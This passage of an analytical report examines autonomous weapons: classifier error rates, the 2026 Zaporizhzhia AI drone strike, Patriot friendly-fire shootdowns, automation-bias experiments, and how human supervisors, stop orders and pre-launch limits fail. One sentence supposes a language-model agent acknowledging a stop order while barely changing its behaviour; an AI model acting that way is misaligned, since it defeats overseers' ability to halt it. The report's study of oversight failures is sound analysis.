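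It correctly selects 0.95 × 20 = 19 targets. It also selects 0.005 × 9,980, or about 50, other objects. Of its 69 selections, roughly 72% are therefore wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *s* the share of targets found and *f* the share of other objects wrongly flagged, then:

share of selections that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + sp)

A test can easily hide this problem. If half the test pictures show targets, the same classifier is wrong in only about 0.5% of its selections. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure even though most of the drone's selections in the field would be wrong.

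The table shows how the result changes under different arrangements. The second sensor, perhaps a heat camera, confirms 90% of the true targets that the first one selects. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it wrongly confirms 5% of the false targets.

| Arrangement | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, one sensor | 19 | 50 | 72% |
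| The same in fog (finds 80% of targets, wrongly flags 2% of the rest) | 16 | 200 | 93% |
| 500 objects picked at random, including 1 target | 1 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 500 objects where scouts have located 15 of the targets | 14 | 2.4 | 15% |
| Whole area, second sensor with independent errors | 17 | 2.5 | 13% |
| Whole area, second sensor that wrongly confirms half the false selections | 17 | 25 | 59% |
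| 500 objects with 15 targets, second sensor with independent errors | 13 | 0.1 | 1% |

Searching a smaller area reduces the number of mistakes, but it reduces the share of identifications that are wrong only if targets are more common there, so whoever launches the drone must already know roughly where the enemy is. A second sensor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. A heat camera can rule out a cold haystack, but a bus with a warm engine may pass both checks. Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing some real targets, which an army under attack may not want to accept.

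Engineers could instead improve the classifier, but to bring the share of wrong selections down to 10% over the whole area, they would have to cut its rate of false flags from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 4,700.

These figures are invented, and they don't mean that 72% of attacks would kill civilians, because many of the 50 wrong selections might be haystacks or wrecked vehicles. A drone that can attack only once could also pick the highest-scoring of all 69 objects, which would usually be better than attacking the first to pass the threshold. But attacking a correctly identified object can still be unlawful, for example when a tank's crew is trying to surrender.

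### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Three days earlier, Russia had begun using an AI version of the Molniya there in large numbers, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, cited in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026).

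Most public information comes from a *New York Times* investigation published on August 24, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

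The first reports gave a different account. On the evening of the strike, RBC-Ukraine quoted the regional governor as saying that a drone had hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars, killing two people and wounding nine, including an eight-year-old boy. KP.UA quoted the emergency service, which referred to strikes by several drones. Neither report mentions a wall. They may describe the same explosion imprecisely, or another drone in the group may have reached the station.

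In the wreckage, investigators found a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antenna. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that Nvidia identified the module from photographs and denied selling it in Russia. The module was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could match against its camera view to stay on course. It also held code listing the kinds of object the software was trained to attack, reportedly including propane tanks. Defenders can use this list to decide which objects to cover or build dummies of.

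This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but it comes almost entirely from Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza points out that the reporters photographed modules from two other Molniyas, and that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

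### How much the drone chose

Published accounts differ on how much people had decided before the launch, although they mostly draw on the same investigation. At one extreme, OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes a drone that "independently selected and struck a gas station". At the other, Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that operators had programmed the drone to destroy the propane tanks at a petrol station.

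Most accounts fall in between. Meduza, The Insider and CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) report that operators chose the station and the software chose the target there. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* is slightly more cautious, saying that operators sent the drone to the station's area and that propane tanks were the likely target.

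The middle version is the most credible because it fits both the stored terrain pictures and the list of objects in the code. The OECD's version is the least credible because in it the software chose the station itself. The difference affects how the weapon should be classified. A drone that picks a petrol station out of a whole city is clearly autonomous under the American definition. If people had already chosen one set of tanks, a lawyer could argue that the tanks were a "specific target group" and the drone was only semi-autonomous.

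### What caused the deaths

On the published evidence, the immediate cause was a navigation failure, in which the drone hit a wall on the way to its target. A drone can work out where it is by matching pictures of the terrain, but that alone does not show whether a building is in its path. Nobody has published an explanation of why this one failed to clear the building. Wind or damage from air defences might have pushed it off course, or it might have detected the tanks and flown straight at them.

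No published evidence points to a recognition error or rules one out. If the software had mistaken something beside the wall for a propane tank and the drone had dived at it, the wreckage would look much the same. Investigators infer the intended target from the list in the code and the drone's direction of flight.

The decision to launch explains more of what happened than the navigation or the recognition does. People sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, in daytime, when customers and passers-by were likely to be there. Even if its navigation and recognition had worked perfectly, the drone would have hit a propane tank and might have killed more people than it did. On July 9, according to the news agency UNN, another Russian drone hit a petrol station in the city, killing one person and wounding three.

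### Why nobody can check what the drone saw

An army jams a drone by broadcasting noise on the frequencies the drone and its operator use, so that neither can pick out the other's signal. Designers can get around this by removing the radio link. As dev.ua notes, the drones in the Zaporizhzhia attacks gave the defenders no channel to jam or take over. But a piloted drone's link also carries video back to the operator, and a recording can show what was in front of the camera during the attack. Without a link, any pictures exist only on board, and the explosion may destroy them.

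Some of the Molniyas failed to explode, and investigators could read their memory. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore goes a little too far in concluding that it becomes impossible to verify what such drones saw or targeted, even after the strike. But the investigators have described only terrain pictures and code, which show what the drones were supposed to look for. They have not described any footage from the final approach or any record of the classifier's scores.

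Designers could make a drone store both in a tough recorder, but the attacker would have little reason to want one, since it would usually end up in enemy hands. Without pictures from the drones that missed or hit the wrong thing, the attacker's own engineers also can't measure how often the classifier fails in combat, and they may go on relying on their test figures.

### The test near Bakhmut

A Ukrainian test two years earlier had the same gap. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone company Aero Center, described it to *New Scientist* in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front line in a "Terminator Mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The drones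 were to find and attack any target in a set area.

AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was no connection to the autonomous drones and no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The Ukrainians inferred that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers.

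Almost everything public about the test comes from Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes drones and could benefit from the attention. Other weapons were also killing people on that front, so a body found afterwards is weak evidence that a drone killed the person. The count is also low for ten drones. The rest may have missed, hit the same targets again or attacked something the later flight did not find. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, adds that it's unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots, and that drones that attack anything in an area risk hitting civilians or their own side.

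The company has not repeated the test. InternetUA also cites a Ukrainian commander who says his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions. But Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, according to Meduza.

The Bakhmut drones avoided part of the recognition problem by treating almost everything as a target. A drone that may attack anything in an area does not have to tell a soldier from a farmer. Whether it kills the right people then depends on someone having made sure that no farmers or friendly soldiers are there.

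### Can a learned system be predictable enough?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that weapons based on machine learning are too unpredictable for the laws of war. Such weapons respond to many details of their surroundings and may exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, so nobody can fully predict or explain their choices in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

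The argument's claim about unforeseen opportunities fits some learning systems better than others. To support it, Castellanos-Jankiewicz links to a 2019 experiment in which simulated players learned tricks over many rounds of hide-and-seek. A classifier, by contrast, usually stops learning before anyone installs it in a drone, and it then gives the same picture the same scores every time. It is hard to predict mainly because nobody can list all the pictures it will process.

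Limits on a mission can shorten that list. Suppose a weapon is allowed to attack only one class of warship, in open sea without other traffic, for twenty minutes. It will meet few objects, and testers can collect pictures of the likely ones from many angles. Limiting the time also helps on land. If 100 civilian vehicles an hour use a road and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them, a drone that watches the road for an hour has about a 39% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. If it watches for ten minutes, the chance is about 8%. The commander still can't predict each decision, but can estimate how often the weapon will be wrong and decide whether to launch it. The American directive's limits on time and area rest on similar reasoning.

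This reply is convincing for the warship but much less so for a drone that hunts trucks near a town. The estimate depends on how well the commander knows what is in the area, and what is there can change after launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the software learns what a type of target looks like without being shown the object it will attack, so nobody has checked that object before the drone loses contact. Tight limits also remove some of the military benefit, since armies want self-directed weapons partly for targets they can't locate in advance.

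By most accounts, operators in the Zaporizhzhia strike had restricted the drone to one petrol station, and its software looked for a short list of objects. Those limits made the drone's targets easier to predict, but it still flew into a wall above people who had taken shelter.

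## Why a human supervisor may fail to stop it

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off. Other weapons keep a link to a supervisor, who can prevent a mistaken attack only if several things go right, often within seconds. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that trained soldiers can fail at this even with a minute to act.

### From the report to the stop order

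Suppose the drone over the valley has a working radio. It selects a tractor, which its software has labelled a tank. The supervisor can save the driver only if the drone reports what it is about to attack and the link carries the report. The supervisor then has to notice the report, understand that the vehicle is a tractor and decide to abort. The stop order has to arrive before the drone reaches the tractor.

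A drone reports only what its software has computed, so if it mistakes a tractor for a tank, the supervisor may see only a tank symbol and a score of 98%. A hill or a jammer may block the report. The supervisor may be looking at another drone, or may need several seconds to make sense of a grainy picture. Someone who does suspect a mistake may still hesitate, because calling off an attack on a real tank could also lead to deaths. The stop order may fail to reach the drone, and a language-model agent that receives it might acknowledge it but barely change its behavior.

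If each of the six steps works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the supervisor stops only about 74% of mistaken attacks (0.95⁶).

### A budget of ten seconds

Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres per second and identifies its target 300 metres away, which leaves 300 / 30 = 10 seconds before impact. The link takes 1 second to carry both the drone's report and the supervisor's order to stop. The supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice the report, 5 to understand it and 2 to decide. The total is 11 seconds, so the order arrives one second after the explosion, even though the link worked and the supervisor made the right decision.

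For a drone that identifies its target at distance *d* and flies at speed *v*, the order arrives in time only if:

d / v > t(link) + t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide)

This drone would have to identify the tractor from more than 330 metres away, or from farther if it needs time to pull out of its dive. The table shows what happens when engineers or commanders change one part of the arrangement.

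| Arrangement | Seconds available | Seconds needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Alarm cuts noticing to 1 second | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Clearer picture cuts understanding to 3 seconds | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Alarm and clearer picture | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| Drone slows to 20 metres per second | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| Drone identifies the target at 600 metres | 20 | 11 | +9 |
| Drone circles for 20 seconds before it dives | 30 | 11 | +19 |
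| Drone flies at 100 metres per second | 3 | 11 | −8 |
| Supervisor must first deal with another drone's report | 10 | 21 | −11 |

A faster link would hardly help, since it could save at most one second. A one-second margin isn't safe because people's reaction times vary. If the total time averages 9 seconds and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the order comes too late about 31% of the time. Lowering the average to 7 seconds reduces that to about 7%.

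The changes that give the supervisor the most time also reduce the drone's military effectiveness the most. A drone that slows down or circles is easier to shoot down and gives its target time to hide. At 600 metres, the tractor fills only a quarter as many pixels, so both the software and the supervisor are more likely to misidentify it.

Even if the drone needs approval for each attack, a supervisor in a hurry may approve an attack on a tractor.

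### The Tornado

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system since the late 1970s.

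Late on March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), as the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot missile system's stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

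The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery had not loaded the second, unencrypted identification code that all coalition aircraft also used. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Their training taught them to fire early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

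The American investigation concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined. The crew had six times as long as the supervisor in the valley, but they had almost no information in front of them that contradicted the machine.

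### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either didn't know or forgot that a battery in automatic mode would fire at once. A battery fired, and its interceptor, using its own seeker to look for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

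The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different account from US Central Command, in which two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered two launches. Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile.

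The false track Hawley describes would explain that, and he led the Army's later study of the human errors involved. But he published his account fourteen years after the event, and the full official reports are classified. The two accounts differ on whether anybody meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the added safeguard failed because a single order both prepared the launchers and released the missile. In the official version, the operators treated matching reports as independent confirmation, although the reports all contained the same mistake.

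An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why the crews trusted the system

Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units in the war, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Even rare misidentifications could therefore account for a large share of the shots, as with the drone that searches for a few tanks.

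The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. It blamed the shootdowns partly on an operating procedure designed for heavy missile attacks, under which the system ran mostly on its own and the crews trusted it. It recommended giving operators more control and criticised poor links between units, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

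Hawley traces the problem to decisions made long before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crews did not learn this in training. The Army had also reduced training after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to have done well. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

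Better training can't remove the difficulty of watching a machine that is nearly always right. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but the crews still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script. Hawley would keep automatic mode, because operators who tried to control every shot during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed.

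### Experiments on automation bias

Hawley attributes the crews' behaviour to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice more readily than its accuracy justifies. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can also cause deaths. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship computer's correct identification of the aircraft.

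Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest military experiment on the subject, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, participants identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

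Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But the estimate for the most experienced group is based on few people, and changing an answer is not a mistake when the advice is right.

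In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, against 9% for the civilians. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after statistical adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests that they paid attention to its reliability.

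Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust, because they seem to count people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer. The results are encouraging about training, but they can't show that training caused the difference, because the civilians took the test three years earlier and the cadets were volunteers who did better in practice. The study also did not test whether people notice a mistake when the machine raises no alarm, which is a large part of a supervisor's job.

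People defer much more when they can't check the answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark, had to recall which it contained, and later chose whether to fire a missile. A robot that had warned them it could be wrong agreed or disagreed with their answers at random.

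When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In those cases, accuracy fell to 53.8% in the laboratory and 41.3% online, compared with 72.1% and 65.0% for first answers overall. The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real targeting. Still, a supervisor who has five seconds to study a blurred picture is in a situation more like theirs than like that of someone comparing a visible wing with a diagram.

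Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After their adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed it again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the results suggest that replacing an AI adviser with a human one would not by itself make a supervisor more independent.

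### A picture that goes out of date

A supervisor also needs to know what has happened since the last report. If the latest picture of the valley is ten minutes old, a bus that was ten kilometres from the radar, driving towards it at 60 kilometres an hour, could now be next to it.

The drone's own decisions add to the uncertainty. Suppose it chooses a new route or search area every ten minutes, and the supervisor has a 95% chance of predicting each choice correctly. After 14 choices, or two hours and twenty minutes, the chance that the supervisor has predicted them all is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. A wrong guess can also make later ones worse, because the supervisor then has the wrong idea of where the drone is.

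When contact returns, the supervisor has to catch up before making any useful decision. Hawley notes that people who have been out of active control are slower to detect a problem and to take over. The drone could send a short list of what has changed, but its software would determine which changes the supervisor learns about first.

The drone's reports can also hide its errors. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that commanders may infer the results of an attack from the same data systems that shaped the decision to attack. If the drone destroys the tractor and reports a destroyed tank, the map shows one fewer tank and nobody has a reason to check whether the attack killed a farmer.

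Even people close to the action can lose track of what is happening. On December 22, 2024, hours after an American strike on Yemen's Houthi rebels, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets returning to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other. People ordered both shots, but according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the data link had repeatedly failed and the sailors on watch didn't know that the ship's identification system was not working. The ship's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

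The ship fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., according to Marine Corps Times (2025), so the crew had very little time to learn from the first mistake. The Navy's investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness. Task & Purpose reports that the investigation also faulted the admiral in charge of the carrier's group for not preventing the second shot.

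### When the enemy jams the link

Armies most want self-directed weapons where the enemy jams their radios, which is also where supervision is weakest. A link good enough for close supervision would often let a pilot fly a drone remotely, so the army would have less need for self-direction.

Jamming does not affect every weapon equally. A gun that defends a base, for example, can be connected to its operator by cable. If jamming is only partial, a stop order may get through when video does not, because it contains far less data. The supervisor could then stop a drone but might not know that it was about to hit a tractor.

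Designers must also decide what a drone does when it loses contact with its supervisor. If it breaks off its attack, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. If it continues, jamming leaves the supervisor unable to stop it from harming bystanders. It could instead attack only targets that a person approved before the link failed. A person would still have approved each attack, but that approval may be out of date by the time the drone strikes, and the drone couldn't pursue new targets.

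### Control before launch

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that a commander doesn't need a communications link to control a drone, because checks and limits set before launch can provide much of that control. These decisions don't require split-second reactions, and a jammer can't undo them if the drone keeps to its limits.

Annett and Giordano describe human authority moving from the moment of action to the design and authorisation of a system. They see this as a problem because responsibility spreads among designers, commanders and operators until it is hard to say who caused an outcome. Limits set beforehand also can't adapt to changes after launch, such as a bus arriving at the target.

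The loss of the Tornado is evidence both for and against relying on controls set in advance. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were such a control, and they were too broad. Narrower criteria based on Iraq's known weapons might have saved the aircraft without requiring anyone to overrule the machine within a minute. But they might also have left the Patriot crew undefended against a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

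## How many weapons acting together can fail

The criteria that led a Patriot battery to misclassify the Tornado were part of the system's design, so other batteries could have made the same mistake. When an army uses many autonomous weapons, they can fail together because they share a flaw, because a swarm behaves in a way nobody planned, or because they and the enemy's weapons keep reacting to each other. Testing one weapon at a time may not reveal any of these problems.

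### One flaw in every weapon

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a day, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. If the failures are independent, the army can expect about one a day (1,000 × 0.001). The chance of a day without any is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4%.

Now suppose all 1,000 drones run software with the same flaw, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking effect on any given day, and they fail only when it does. The average is still one failure a day. But on 999 days out of 1,000 nothing goes wrong, and on the remaining day all 1,000 drones attack the wrong targets.

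Experience is an unreliable way to detect a shared flaw. The army would see about 30 independent failures a month, so it would learn their rate within weeks. But it would have a 69% chance (0.999³⁶⁵) of going a whole year without seeing the shared flaw, and its commanders might reasonably conclude that the drones were safe.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes eight American F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not identified this interaction.

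Real fleets usually fall between the two extremes, because a flaw may affect only the drones that encounter a certain kind of vehicle or weather. An army could also install different software in different drones, but that would cost more, and programs that learned from the same photos might still make the same mistakes. One advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every drone at once.

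Scharre argues that people are less prone to this kind of failure because they differ from one another, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake. This is true of most mistakes, but shared training can make people more alike, as it did with the Patriot crews.

### The damage done before people regain control

Scharre's central argument is that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on how often it fails and how much damage it can do before people correct or stop it. This "damage potential" grows with the power of the warhead, the number of shots, the speed of attack, the area the weapon can reach and the time people need to intervene.

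He compares four weapons that could all use the same faulty software to find radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong one. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself in its only attack. A reusable drone that needs approval for each shot may hit one wrong target, but its operator can then refuse to approve more shots. Without that requirement, the same drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

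For a whole fleet, a rough estimate is:

wrong attacks = number of weapons × attacks per minute × minutes until people stop them

The number of wrong attacks cannot exceed the number of missiles on board. If 200 faulty drones each carry four missiles and fire one every ten minutes, stopping them after ten minutes will still allow about 200 wrong attacks. After 40 minutes, the drones will have fired all 800 missiles, and a stop order will make no difference.

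The Patriot shootdowns fit this argument. Scharre writes in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), an article for the Washington think tank CNAS, that the US military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion after the second shootdown. By then, an American F-16 pilot had also destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft. Scharre believes a version nobody could halt would have shot down more friendly aircraft. But the second shootdown came eleven days after the first, despite new precautions.

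Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that "normal accidents" are inevitable over time in systems whose many parts interact in unexpected ways and affect each other too quickly for people to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several automatic safety devices reacted within 13 seconds of the first fault. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. People who supervise a malfunctioning fleet may likewise need much longer to understand the problem than to send a stop order.

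One objection is that a weapon with rare but large failures might kill fewer people over a long war than soldiers who make frequent small mistakes. Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons might fail less often than weapons under human control. He puts more weight on the worst case, because mass attacks on friendly forces could make an army lose a battle, and mistaken attacks in a crisis could start a war. His comparison also suggests ways to limit the damage without a person approving every shot, such as using fewer missiles and shortening their flights.

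Malicious software can keep spreading, whereas a missile system has to stop when it runs out of missiles. Scharre notes that Stuxnet, a cyber weapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries, although its built-in safeguards prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017, much of it outside Ukraine, its target.

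### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate, often by following simple rules. Scharre compares swarms to ants, termites and bees. A swarm can behave in a way that nobody programmed into any single drone.

Suppose ten drones guard two roads, and each follows the rule "if fewer than three drones are watching a road, fly to it." All ten start over the northern road. They learn at the same moment that nobody is watching the southern one, so all ten fly south and leave the northern road unwatched. They then all fly back. Every drone follows its rule correctly, but one road is always unwatched. Engineers could fix this by making each drone wait a random time before moving, if they found the problem in testing.

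Mistaken attacks are a greater danger when drones influence each other's identifications. Suppose each of 20 drones has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a bus for a missile launcher. As a safeguard, the swarm attacks only if at least three drones identify it as one. The chance of a mistaken attack is then about 8%.

To find targets faster, engineers now let each drone report what it has identified to the others, which makes them more likely to agree. If a report raises each remaining drone's chance of misidentifying the bus to 30%, the swarm will almost certainly attack once any drone has made the mistake. The chance of a mistaken attack therefore rises from about 8% to about 64%, which is the chance that at least one of the 20 drones misidentifies the bus on its own. In US Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, people's mistaken reports reinforced each other in a similar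 way.

Engineers can't test every situation a swarm might get into. If each of 20 drones can be in any of five modes, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations, not counting differences in weather or enemy behavior. Engineers can sample these in simulations, and strict limits on the whole group, such as a maximum number of attacks, would hold whatever messages the drones exchanged. The examples here are invented, and the argument that swarms can fail is based more on such reasoning than on a record of accidents like Patriot's.

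### When two sides' weapons react to each other

Two forces can also escalate a fight that neither commander wants. Suppose each side's software answers every strike with one that is 1.2 times as large. If the first strike has size *s*₀, the size after *n* answers is:

*s*ₙ = *s*₀ × 1.2ⁿ

Two sides can escalate a conflict without intending to. If each tries to match the other's last strike but overestimates its size by 20%, the tenth retaliatory strike will be about 6.2 times as large as the strike that started the exchange.

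The table shows the size of the latest strike as a multiple of the first.

| How the sides answer | After 10 answers | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both with 0.8 times the last strike | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Both with an equal strike | 1 | 1 |
| Both with 1.2 times the last strike | 6.2 | 38 |
| Both with 1.5 times the last strike | 58 | 3,325 |
| One side with 1.5 times, the other with 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

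The last row shows that one side can calm the exchange alone if its restraint outweighs the other side's escalation. Speed determines whether people have time to order that restraint. Commanders have two and a half days before the sixfold increase if each answer takes six hours, but less than two minutes if each takes ten seconds.

Real fighting would not follow this formula for long, because ammunition runs out and commanders run short of targets they are willing to attack. But fear of a surprise attack could make the first few steps steeper. According to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, stealthy weapons and swarms are hard to detect and could threaten a country's nuclear forces or their command systems. A government that expects such an attack has a reason to let its own weapons respond quickly.

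Failures of this kind are usually compared to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. The first official report blamed a program that carried out a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale, and prices collapsed. Other researchers dispute this account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation that had allegedly contributed to the crash.

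Trading firms, like armies, hide their programs from competitors, so nobody can test in advance how the programs will interact. But Scharre points out that a stock market has a regulator, whereas nobody can halt both sides in a war. The regulator responded to the crash with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too quickly. On one day in August 2015, they stopped trading more than 1,000 times.

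The comparison with markets also fails in ways that make war look less dangerous. Trading programs can react almost instantly and any number of times, whereas a drone has to fly to its target and can fire only the weapons it carries. Cyber attacks and close-range air defences come closest to the speed of a market. However, the lives lost when a ship sinks can't be recovered the way share prices can.

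### People playing with fast machines

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, explored this kind of escalation in a war game for their report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China dominated its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

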